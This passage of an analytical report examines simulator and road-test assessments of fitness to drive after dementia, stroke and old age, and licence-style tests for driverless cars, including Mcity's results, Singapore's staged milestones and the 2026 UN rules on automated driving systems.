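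Trafikverket had warned in December 2025 that it would need about 18 months to set up the assessments. It has to train its first examiners with Dutch help and expects to offer the assessment in five to ten places at first. It does not know how many people will apply, partly because the effects of the relaxed standard have only begun to show. To start on 1 March 2027, it needed a government decision by 30 April 2026, and a later decision would delay the start by about as much. Two days before that deadline, the transport committee (Trafikutskottet) reviewed the government's progress in *Riksdagens skrivelser till regeringen* (2026). The government had told parliament only that it was still preparing the matter, almost six years after parliament's request. No later decision is known.

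## Simulator assessment after stroke, with dementia and in old age

Sweden tested drivers in a simulator because the law barred them from driving on the road. People who have had a stroke or are in the early stage of dementia can often still take a road test, so a simulator is useful for them only if it provides information that the road test and much cheaper tests at a desk do not.

### How a clinician decides

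Assessment usually starts with a doctor, and some cases go no further. *Driving and dementia*, a British clinical pathway from 2014, treats people with moderate to severe dementia as unfit to drive, and many patients give up their licences voluntarily. Mild dementia is harder to judge, partly because it has no clear definition. British clinicians have to advise these patients about driving, but many feel ill-equipped for it, as Olsen notes in *Improving the assessment of driving safety in dementia (IMPASS)* (2025).

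In doubtful cases a clinician may interview the patient and a relative about near misses and fines, though a relative who depends on the patient for lifts may understate the problems. Tests of attention, reaction time and spatial skills often follow, and the last step is an on-road assessment. In the Australian version described in *On-Road Driving Remediation After Acquired Brain Injury* (2026), an occupational therapist scores an 18-kilometre drive while an instructor gives scripted directions in a car with dual controls.

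A simulator, if the clinic has one, comes between the desk tests and the road test. *Prediction of Fitness to Drive in Patients with Alzheimer's Dementia* (Piersma, Fuermaier and colleagues, 2016) reports that it is not part of the standard evaluation. Clinicians who use one normally treat the result as one input among several.

### Eighty-one drivers with Alzheimer's disease

Piersma and colleagues studied whether a clinic could predict the result of a driver's road test. They recruited 81 Dutch drivers with mild Alzheimer's disease who still had a licence and wanted to keep driving. Each had an interview, a set of cognitive tests and about half an hour in a fixed-base simulator. On another day they drove their own cars for 45 minutes with an expert from CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. The experts knew that the driver might have cognitive problems, but did not know the diagnosis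 or any earlier result. They passed 35 patients, failed 41 and rated 5 as doubtful. The researchers counted the doubtful patients as unfit.

Four simulator measures together gave the best prediction:

- how fast the patient approached a junction where he had to give way;
- how often he collided;
- how hard the car behind had to brake when he joined a motorway;
- how much of a gap he left to the car in front after joining.

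These measures correctly classified 75% of the 56 patients with usable drives. Half of those patients had passed the on-road test, so chance accuracy was 50%. The cognitive tests correctly classified 82% of 77 patients.

Piersma and colleagues also compared the methods on the 55 patients who had complete data. For a randomly chosen pair of one fit and one unfit patient, the cognitive tests would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time, the simulator 86% and the interviews 80%. The single measure most closely related to the road result was a hazard perception test in which patients looked at 25 photographs and chose whether to brake, release the accelerator or keep their speed. Those who passed on the road got 15.2 right on average, and those who failed got 12.0.

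Adding the simulator to the interviews and cognitive tests helped only a little. The statistical model then explained 61.5% of the variation in road results, up from 58.6%, an increase that was only just statistically significant. With all three methods and the best threshold, the researchers classified 51 of the 55 patients (92.7%) correctly. But they had selected the measures, weighted them and chosen the threshold using these same patients, so overfitting probably inflates the figure. They say the approach is not ready for use until someone replicates the findings in an independent group.

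The collision counts are a further reason for caution. In the first drive through the junctions, patients averaged 0.55 collisions and healthy older drivers 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 89% of the healthy drivers passed the on-road test, compared with 43% of the patients. Many of the collisions may therefore reflect how hard the simulator was to drive.

### The patients without a score

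The simulator analysis excluded 23 of the 81 patients (28%) and 24 of the 45 healthy drivers (53%) because of simulator sickness, even though the researchers had taken precautions such as leaving out sharp turns. As in the Swedish test, participants drove straight on at every junction. One more patient had to stop because they could not steer the simulator, and another because they panicked.

Of the 26 patients without complete data, 19 (73%) were unfit by the road result, compared with 49% of the patients with complete data. The simulator results therefore come from a group that drove better than the patients a clinic would see. Piersma and colleagues cite earlier work that found no link between simulator sickness and driving performance, but in their own sample the patients who got sick failed more often.

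For the 55 patients with complete data, the combined method wrongly failed three and wrongly passed one. If the authority relied on the method alone and the CBR experts were always right, then for every 100 patients assessed, about 5 fit drivers would lose their licences and about 2 unfit drivers would keep theirs. With a stricter threshold, no unfit drivers would keep their licences, but about 9 fit drivers would lose theirs. Neither calculation covers patients who cannot finish the simulator drive, though a clinic still has to make a decision about them.

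### A virtual copy of the road route

A simulated drive and a road test might disagree simply because they contain different tasks. In *Validation of a virtual driver assessment tool for older drivers*, Li, Eramudugolla and Anstey built a virtual copy of parts of a Canberra road-test route to remove that difference. They used aerial maps and street photographs, and ran the copy on a desktop simulator with a games-console steering wheel. An occupational therapist helped choose the difficult sections and trained a researcher to score them by the same criteria as on the road. Drivers followed spoken directions in four scenarios and had to find a hospital using road signs in the fifth.

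Forty-four drivers aged 65 to 88 took part, and 39 finished. The virtual score had a correlation of 0.445 with the therapist's road rating, while an existing screening battery that measures reaction time, motion perception and balance had a correlation of 0.440. Li and colleagues describe the virtual score's correlation as stronger than those of existing screening tests, but a difference of 0.005 is not meaningful with 39 people.

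On the road, 11 of the 39 failed. Li and colleagues report that the virtual drive identified 67% of those who failed and passed 79% of those who passed. They also report that 92.6% of the people it passed would pass on the road, but the other figures imply about 86%, a modest improvement on the 72% of the whole group who passed.

The hospital scenario's score was related to the road rating, but the link for the four scenarios with spoken directions was not statistically significant. Finding a route while driving may expose problems that following instructions does not. Sickness could also explain the result, because drivers who felt ill early did worse in the first four scenarios, and the hospital scenario always came last.

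Li and colleagues screened volunteers by telephone for motion sickness, but five of the 44 (11%) still withdrew. They estimate that about 20% of older adults are too prone to motion sickness to take such a test. The five who withdrew had road ratings similar to the others', so there was no sign of the Dutch pattern, though five people are too few to rule it out. Three of the five were women, compared with 15% of those who finished, so the results mostly describe older men. The volunteers also did better on some screening tests than other drivers in the larger study they came from.

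Two other studies found similarly weak agreement. Costello, Barco and colleagues, in *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, used the same system to score the errors of 61 people aged 66 to 92 in a simulator and on the road, and the results corresponded only modestly. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, tested 30 healthy young drivers on the road and in two simulators running the same software, one a full-size car with a surrounding screen and the other a desktop set. The two simulators gave largely the same results, but these had little relation to the errors an expert recorded on the road. A more realistic cabin alone would therefore probably not have improved the agreement in Canberra.

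Groeger and Murphy also found that drivers who did well in one simulated scenario did not necessarily do well in another. They conclude that driving consists of many largely separate tasks. If so, a short simulated drive needs to include the tasks that a patient's illness affects, because good lane-keeping is weak evidence of good merging. The study may understate how well a simulator would work in a clinic, because correlations tend to be lower among healthy, licensed drivers, who differ less in ability than patients do.

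### Drivers after a stroke

In *Screening Fitness to Drive After Stroke Across Demographic Subgroups*, Vander Veen, Johnston and colleagues (2025) reviewed the tests that predict fitness to drive after a stroke. They included studies that accepted a pass on a simulated drive, as well as on a road test, as evidence of fitness. This assumes that the two passes mean much the same thing, but the weak agreement in Canberra and elsewhere gives reason to doubt that.

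Desk tests set a high standard for a simulator to beat. In 2006 Akinwuntan and colleagues gave 68 Belgian stroke patients the Stroke Driver's Screening Assessment, in which people cross out groups of dots, place cards in a grid by direction and match road signs to situations. It predicted the road-test result with a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 94.1%. Together with the other published figures, these imply that it was right for 59 of the 68 patients. A Nordic version did less well among 110 Swedish patients, with 78% of one kind of prediction and 84% of the other correct. Vander Veen and colleagues rate this assessment and a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order as the best predictors. They also found that studies included too few women, people under 55 and people from low-income countries.

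Some researchers are more optimistic about simulators. *Impact of left vs. right hemisphere stroke on driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated driving predicted road results with 91% accuracy, but acknowledges that assessors usually prefer a road test as the final measure.

The case for simulators in rehabilitation is stronger. *Predictors of Return to Driving in Patients With Acquired Brain Injury*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that simulator-based training made patients about 3.4 times as likely to pass the road test. If that figure is an odds ratio, a pass rate of 50% would rise to about 77%.

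### Why the road test remains the standard

Studies that compare a simulated drive with a road drive treat any disagreement as the simulator's error. Researchers accept this because a road test is close to ordinary driving and authorities already base licences on it. Crashes would be a better standard, but they are too rare for studies of this size. In the Canberra study, neither the simulator score nor the road rating was related to the crashes drivers recalled from the previous five years, but few drivers recalled any.

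*Navigating a Misty Road*, a 2025 review of driving with multiple sclerosis, notes that medical road assessments also vary with the instructor, the time of day and the weather. The Canberra rating scale runs from 1 to 10, and according to its description, whether drivers rated 5 or 6 would pass a Canberra driving test depends partly on "luck of the test route". Li and colleagues set their pass mark at 6, and the average rating was 6.14, so luck could have decided the result for many drivers.

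Failure rates among older drivers without a relevant diagnosis also vary widely. About 11% of the healthy drivers in the Dutch study did not pass outright, compared with 28% in Canberra and about a third of the normally sighted drivers in Sweden. Both the groups and the assessors' standards differed, so some drivers judged fit in one study might have failed in another.

Bellagamba, Vionnet and colleagues (2020), in *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments*, found that most of the road tests they reviewed were reasonably reliable, but that there were too few studies of each to recommend any of them. Piersma and colleagues did not know how reliable their road test was and suggest having the same people repeat it. Low reliability in either the road test or the simulator test weakens the correlation between them. If the Canberra road rating had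 a reliability of 0.5 and the virtual drive 0.8 (invented figures), the observed correlation of 0.445 would correspond to about 0.70 between the underlying skills.

However, inconsistent marking cannot explain every disagreement between simulator and road test. Groeger and Murphy checked their expert's road scoring and found it reliable, yet the simulators still did not predict the scores. Researchers should measure how reliable the road test is before blaming it for a simulator's poor results.

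### A framework for simulator assessment

Campos, Bédard and colleagues (2017), in *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators*, set out what a sound assessment needs. Their framework records the consensus of researchers, clinicians and representatives of other organisations at a Toronto workshop. They consider even the most advanced simulators insufficient to settle a licensing decision, but see a role for them between the desk tests and the road. They ask anyone who designs such an assessment to:

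- use terms consistently, for example by not calling a test of vehicle control a test of safety;
- show that scores are valid, that different assessors agree and that a driver gets a similar result on another day;
- match the scenarios to the impairment, so that a driver with a prosthetic limb faces demanding steering and braking, and one with dementia also has to plan a route;
- choose the outcome measures in advance instead of searching through everything the software records;
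- publish null results and sickness rates.

By these criteria, the Canberra test had suitable scenarios but no evidence yet that a driver would get the same score twice. The Dutch researchers reported sickness fully but selected their simulator measures after seeing which ones predicted the road result.

Campos and colleagues also recommend three possible results: pass, fail and indeterminate. This would reduce the number of road tests without forcing a verdict on borderline drivers. They don't say how accurate a pass or fail must be. Piersma and colleagues, who also suggest a middle category, cite a target of at least 90% for both sensitivity and specificity. Their combined method reached 96% sensitivity and 89% specificity.

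With two of the published thresholds, 23 of the 55 patients in the Dutch data clearly pass, 26 clearly fail and 6 fall into a middle category. The table applies different policies to all 81 patients, again treating the CBR verdict as correct.

| Policy, per 100 patients | Fit drivers who lose their licence | Unfit drivers who keep it | Road tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail everyone without a complete score | 12 | 1 | 0 |
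| Give them a road test instead | 4 | 1 | 32 |
| Give them and the borderline patients a road test | 2 | 0 | 40 |

The last policy makes the fewest errors and still avoids 60 road tests in every 100. These figures are optimistic because the thresholds come from the same patients. Most of the remaining road tests are for people without a complete score, so reducing simulator sickness would avoid more tests than refining the thresholds.

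### What licensing authorities accept

In 2016, the official Dutch relicensing procedure for people with dementia used the CBR road assessment. A doubtful result was not enough to renew a licence, but the driver could try again after lessons or changes to the car. Patients who passed the road drive in the Dutch study could use that result to apply for relicensing.

In Britain, the 2014 pathway cites the British Psychological Society's view that an on-road assessment at an accredited mobility centre is the "gold standard". The road assessment in the 2026 Australian study was designed to comply with a manual from VicRoads, the licensing authority in the state of Victoria. *Use of a Driving Simulator to Facilitate Older People to Return* (Unsworth, White and Lannin, 2020) describes an Australian rehabilitation unit that had patients practise in a simulator before the driver assessment but did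 not use the simulator to decide the outcome.

It is unclear whether the current rules of the Dutch, British and Australian authorities allow a simulator result as supporting evidence. None of these accounts describes an authority that lets a simulated drive decide a medical case, though the Swedish authority came close between 2016 and 2018.

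## Licence tests designed for driverless cars

Several researchers have proposed that an automated driving system should earn a licence much as a learner does, by passing an examination before it drives alone on public roads. People who take a fitness-to-drive assessment have usually driven for decades, so the assessor only has to find out what illness or age has changed, but an automated system has no such driving history.

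Sivak and Schoettle made an early version of the proposal in the University of Michigan paper *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (2015). They wrote that most human licence tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the traffic rules and the physical skills of driving. They argued that driverless cars would vary on the road as people do, because each manufacturer uses its own sensors, maps and software. But they saw no case for graduated licensing, which starts novices off in easier conditions and lifts the restrictions as they gain experience. Practising in daylight makes a novice a better driver in general, but driving in sunshine will not teach a car to handle snow if its sensors cannot cope with it.

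In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. If so, a weak exam would do more harm than a weak checklist, because more people would trust a car that had passed the exam.

### What Cummings would keep and change

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that one person a month died on average during the three years she flew F-18s, and she blames how pilots and their computers worked together. Her 2018 paper, "Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems", is the source of a diagram in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) that arranges human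 abilities in four levels: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise.

Driving takes four levels of ability, from skill (keeping in lane) to rules (stopping at a red light), knowledge (knowing that a child may run after a ball) and expertise (getting through a flooded junction when the traffic lights are out). People learn them in that order because mastering one level frees attention for the next. Computers with good sensors can manage the first level fairly easily, but each higher level is harder to automate, especially when the situation is uncertain.

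A human driving test mostly examines skills and rules. The examiner largely trusts the driver to handle the rest, and the people who qualify military pilots do the same. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation on naval aviation, describes a commanding officer's sign-off as trust in the pilot's decisions when something goes wrong. If Cummings is right about where computers are weak, an examination for software should mostly test what the human test leaves out.

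She would also keep the eyesight test, according to *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), a blog post about one of her radio interviews. The test would have to change a great deal. One quick check is enough for a learner, because someone who can read a number plate across a car park can also recognise a pedestrian. A driverless car combines several kinds of sensor, and its software has to work out what they have detected. Cummings showed the National Academies workshop how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a computer-vision system read it as a speed limit, an error that eyesight tests for people don't need to cover.

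The test would also need many repetitions. Cummings's team recently drove several car models at 40 mph towards an inflatable dummy on a test track, about 200 times in all, and found that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian. A system that misses the dummy 5% of the time has a 60% chance of detecting it on ten approaches in a row, but in 200 approaches it will miss about ten times. The cars tested still need a human driver, but the same method would work for driverless cars.

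Marking the rules part is harder. Cummings told Duke Today (2018) that a human driver will cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist room, but a car that follows rules rigidly would not. An examination that only counted broken rules would reward the car for passing too close. In 2016 she told the Senate Commerce Committee that self-driving cars struggled in rain and snow and could not follow a police officer's gestures. Driverless cars have improved since then, but bad weather and police gestures would still be good test items.

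### Mcity's basic test

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track in Ann Arbor, has turned the idea into a working scheme, the Mcity Safety Assessment Program. The testers need no access to the car's software. Mcity's researchers named the basic test the Driver Licensing Test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) now calls it the Behavioral Competency Test, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 skills.

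In the cut-in scenario, a car in the next lane pulls in front of the car under test. Each case specifies how far ahead the other car is and how much faster or slower it is going. To find realistic values, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. They calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. The test leaves out cases that need almost no braking and cases in which a crash is unavoidable. It grades the rest as low, medium or high risk. In a high-risk case, the car has to brake harder than about 99% of the human drivers did.

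The 14 scenarios contain 783 cases in total, and the software attempts each case three times because its behaviour may vary between attempts. A collision in any attempt fails the scenario, and failing one scenario fails the whole test.

Liu and colleagues gave this test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. They chose it because it was available, and acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

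| Scenario | Cases | Attempts ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Following a vehicle | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle alongside drifts into the lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
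| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 2.8% | Fail |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Right turn | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Another vehicle joins the roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

The two pedestrian scenarios show why examiners cannot judge software as they judge people. Autoware never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk in 150 attempts, but it had a collision in 79% of attempts when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of everything around it, so the collisions were not caused by a failure to detect the pedestrian. A learner who stops at a crosswalk will nearly always brake for someone who steps out further down the street, so an examiner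 can infer the second behaviour from the first.

A pass or fail result doesn't show how often the car crashed or how cautiously it drove. Autoware failed the left turn because of 7 collisions in 273 attempts, and it got the same result for hitting pedestrians most of the time. The researchers therefore also grade how cautiously the car drives. Autoware over-reacted to 81% of cut-ins and usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left the crosswalk. Such caution doesn't affect whether the car passes, but it can cause a rear-end crash if the car brakes harder than other drivers expect.

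A system that passes every case in a scenario earns a certificate for that skill at a stated confidence level, 95% in this study. The figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass very similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. The assumption would be fairly safe for a human driver, but for software it is one of the things the test should check.

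The results also cover only software drivers. Sweden's simulator test for drivers with visual field loss ran for years before anyone worked out that half of normally sighted drivers would fail it. Mcity's high-risk cases require harder braking than most people use, so ordinary licensed drivers might fail some of them too. An authority that wanted to set a standard of "at least human" driving would need to test a group of human drivers on the same 783 cases.

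### A crash rate from simulated traffic

In Mcity's second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, the software drives laps of a simulated copy of the track, through traffic lights and roundabouts, among simulated drivers and with no fixed scenarios. Occasionally, one of these drivers briefly overlooks one of the six vehicles nearest to it, and may pull out in front of that vehicle or run into it.

The researchers adjusted how often simulated human drivers made each type of mistake until their crashes resembled real ones. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the simulation is realistic, but a close match is expected after tuning it to crash records. Records from a city not used in the tuning would provide a better check. The researchers also had no real data on speeds, traffic density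 or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation. Matching crashes between human drivers also doesn't establish how people would behave around a driverless car. The 2026 UN rules on driverless vehicles also address how far to trust a simulation.

At three crashes per million miles, a simulator that simply copied ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The test therefore makes dangerous manoeuvres more common and corrects for this afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. The estimated share of laps that end in a crash is

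(1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

where n is the number of laps, P(xᵢ) is the probability of the events of lap i in ordinary traffic, q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 if the lap ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. Suppose the test makes a simulated driver 1,000 times as likely to run a particular red light. If the tested car then hits that driver, the collision counts as a thousandth of a crash.

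The program chooses which manoeuvres to make more common by estimating how likely each one is to cause a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the tested software. In theory, the correction keeps the estimated crash rate right on average even when the model is wrong. But the extra testing focuses on moments that would be dangerous for a human driver, and software may fail in others. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If most of a system's failures are of that kind, the test will rarely produce them, and the estimated crash rate will be less certain.

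Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, with an estimated crash rate of about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The exact ratio is unreliable because human crash records miss many minor bumps, while the simulator counts collisions even at under 5 mph. But it is implausible that underreporting explains a thousandfold gap, so Autoware was clearly far worse than a human driver. The estimate also excludes any crashes that its perception software would have caused.

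The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in one particular relative position, and many nearly identical encounters went smoothly. The fault is direct evidence against the assumption behind the basic test's 95%. The researchers reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

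### What Mcity ran on the track

For the basic test, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on the real track. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. In simulation, these two scenarios have 132 cases, each attempted three times. A car that failed one case in ten could plausibly pass ten in a row. Liu and colleagues say they only wanted to show that the method works with real vehicles.

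For the second test, the researchers installed Autoware in a Lincoln, which drove round the real track among virtual cars. The computer again supplied Autoware with those cars' positions. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but "hit" it. The researchers report various crashes consistent with the simulation, but no crash rate. These laps checked whether the software behaved similarly when it controlled a real car with real brakes and tyres, but could not check whether the simulated traffic was realistic.

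Mcity staff wrote in The Hill that they had also given the licensing test to a range of commercial systems, and that it had exposed several deficiencies that required software changes. The two 2026 papers give results only for Autoware and the Tesla. Neither paper compares any system's score with its crashes on public roads, so nobody yet knows whether the scores predict crashes. Waymo would be an obvious candidate for such a comparison because its cars have driven many driverless miles on public roads.

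### Singapore's staged tests

Singapore already requires driverless vehicles to pass tests before they use its roads. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) compares the first test to the circuit that learners drive to get a licence. In 2018, a vehicle had to perform basic manoeuvres and stop for an obstacle on a closed circuit before any road trial, according to LTA's *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (2018). It had to pass stricter tests before moving to more complex areas, and it always carried a safety driver.

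LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes the current scheme, which has two tracks. The track for more mature vehicles is open only to models that have done similar work elsewhere, with several vehicles, for at least a year. These vehicles take the basic circuit test (Milestone 1) and are demonstrated at the site. LTA reviews the operator's documents and remote-control arrangements. The vehicle must then drive its actual route for a period with an operator on board who can intervene before it may run without one.

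Vehicles still under development also start with Milestone 1. Those intended for heavy traffic or complicated junctions must pass Milestone 2, which combines a document review, simulation, harder manoeuvres on the circuit and an on-road test. To go driverless, they must pass Milestone 2, build up a good record and then join the first track. Singapore therefore uses simulation as part of only one test, and always follows it with real driving. A mature model from abroad can apparently skip simulation.

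Singapore's approach resembles graduated licensing, but it avoids Sivak and Schoettle's criticism because a vehicle must demonstrate that it can handle hard roads. Singapore doesn't assume that driving on easy roads will make it better at hard ones. Until then, any mistakes happen in simpler places with someone ready to take over.

According to de Boer's slides on the scheme, each milestone test produces a report with a recommendation, which LTA treats as one of its criteria. Passing a test therefore does not guarantee approval either. Fortune (2025) reported that the transport company ComfortDelGro got permission in December 2025 for road trials, starting with five shuttles, after its first shuttles had completed Milestone 1.

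The standard for going driverless is harder to judge from outside. When a member of parliament asked which quantifiable safety metrics a vehicle has to meet, the acting transport minister answered that it must cover "sufficient distance" on the actual route without the safety operator intervening, and be able to handle various traffic situations there (Ministry of Transport, *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making*, 2026). The answer gives no figure for the distance, which matters because short distances are weak evidence of safety. At Michigan's rate of three crashes per million miles, a fleet would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than the average human driver. Interventions are more frequent than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner, but a cautious operator may intervene when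 the vehicle would have coped.

### Why a pass means less for software

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless car safety, objects that passing a driving test is only half of what a human needs for a licence, and the other half is being at least 16. He knows of no American state that would give even a learner's permit to a 12-year-old, however well she drove. Koopman (2020), in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, treats age as a proxy for maturity, which includes coping with ambiguity, understanding consequences and taking more care when it is unclear what will happen next. Examiners don't test for these abilities because society has decided that most 16-year-olds have enough of them. Nobody knows how to establish that a car does, and Koopman considers machine learning notoriously bad at detecting situations it can't handle.

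The road test relies on the same assumption for situations it doesn't cover. Few candidates have to deal with a burst tyre or failed brakes during the test. A car ran a red light during Koopman's own test, but only by chance. The examiner passes people who have shown basic skills and trusts them to work out the rest as they go.

Human licensing also assumes that candidates want to stay alive. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the example of a pilot, whom everyone expects never to crash on purpose because pilots have a strong instinct for self-preservation. A learner driver likewise has reasons to brake besides passing the test. Software has no such instinct and brakes only if its programming or training makes it.

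In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) add that licensing authorities can rely on minimum ages, supervised lessons and a brief assessment of the candidate because they have long experience of how people develop and drivers must be insured. Koopman and Wagner know of no test that could serve the same purpose for software.

Software can also be fitted to a test more closely than a person can. Koopman and Wagner warn that developers may train a system, perhaps by accident, on the data meant for checking it. In Mcity's cut-in scenario, the other car always keeps a constant speed, follows the same type of curve and ignores the tested car. A developer could tune software to that specific behaviour, much as British learners can pick up the conventions of hazard perception clips. Some developers might be tempted to do this. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip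 Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety.

Software updates also make driverless cars harder to test than human drivers. A person drives much the same a month after passing a test, but a manufacturer can replace a car's software overnight. If it does so halfway through a testing campaign, the results don't fully apply to either version. Koopman and Wagner expect that repeating a full set of road trials before every update would cost too much.

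One pass may also cover a whole fleet. Suppose an examiner wrongly passes 5% of candidates. Out of 1,000 human drivers, about 50 will be bad, each with different weaknesses. If one software system drives all 1,000 cars, there is a 5% chance that all of them are bad and share the same weaknesses. The average number of bad drivers is the same in both cases, but the worst case is far worse with software. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Cummings told Physics Today that Waymo's cars stopped during a power cut because they were waiting to hear from their remote operators. The stopped cars gridlocked the city. A test of one car could not have revealed this problem, because it arose from many cars needing help at once. Singapore's check on remote operations might reveal it if the check includes a surge in requests for help.

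Koopman would replace "being 16" with evidence of good engineering. He argues that engineers design an aircraft to be safe and use tests to check whether their process worked, and that nobody certifies one by flying it to see whether it crashes. Koopman and Wagner also want developers to commit to in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety data after a system is in use, and to act on near misses before anyone gets hurt.

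### What testers can do with software

Examiners can also test software far more extensively than a learner, who could not sit 783 cases three times and then drive 3,500 laps. This partly makes up for the common sense that software lacks, because testers can check separately for many things they would take for granted in a person. Separate checks worked for the two kinds of pedestrian crossing. They can't cover situations that nobody has thought to include, though the random traffic in Mcity's second test produces some of these.

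In a simulator, testers can also replay a failure with the same traffic, change one detail and find out what caused it. A human candidate who takes the same junction again already knows what is coming. Replays aren't always exact, because Autoware can respond differently to the same situation and conditions on a real track never repeat perfectly.

Simulation makes it practical to retest software after an update. Mcity's laps took about 936 hours of running time on rented servers, and more servers would shorten the wait. An authority could require a new run before each release, which would be impractical with millions of miles of road trials. But each rerun also gives the developer another chance to adjust the software to the test. Mcity makes this harder by randomising the traffic on every lap, though the route and the rules that govern the simulated drivers stay the same. An authority could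 keep some routes and scenarios secret and replace them regularly. One correction can also repair a shared fault in every car that receives it, as with Autoware's roundabout fault.

The most modest reply is that a licence test need only set a minimum standard. Henry Liu, who leads the Mcity work, told Fortune (2024) that such a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, just as a driver's test keeps incompetent people off it, but that no test could prevent all crashes. Koopman largely agrees, though he and Liu differ over what else should be required of a car. He thinks a car that cannot pass a driving test has a real problem, and he would include a road test in any certification scheme.

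The results so far support using the test as a minimum. Autoware's failures are a good reason to keep it off public roads, and its problems with perception could only have made them worse. The Tesla's ten passes are very little evidence of whether it could drive unsupervised. The danger is that the minimum becomes the whole standard in practice. Liu also said that a test would reduce resistance from the cities that companies move into, but less resistance would be reasonable only if those cities understood how little a pass proves. Singapore guards against treating the minimum as enough by requiring more testing after a pass at Milestone 1, with an operator still on board.

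## The 2026 UN rules on simulated testing of driverless vehicles

Governments agree on many of their technical rules for vehicles at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. The rules require the manufacturer to argue that its system is safe enough, rather than to pass a fixed examination like the licence-style tests for driverless cars. Much of the manufacturer's evidence can come from its own simulator, so it must also show that the simulator is accurate enough to support the argument.

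### Who is bound, and from when

The World Forum adopted two instruments because its members belong to two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also accommodates other regulatory systems. In the United States, for example, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

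The two texts share a technical foundation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both apply to any system that does the whole driving task within its operational design domain, including motorway systems that let drivers look away but may prompt them to take over again.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 and bind every member that has not objected or opted out.

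The Global Technical Regulation puts a looser obligation on governments and none directly on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text. A member that finds it cannot do so must explain why to the World Forum in writing.

The American response so far is voluntary guidance, on which NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. It may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes the new guidance as the successor to guidance from 2017. China had told the World Forum's working party in January that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in a database of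 vehicle regulations. Britain has yet to write the detailed rules under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes.

### Where the approach came from

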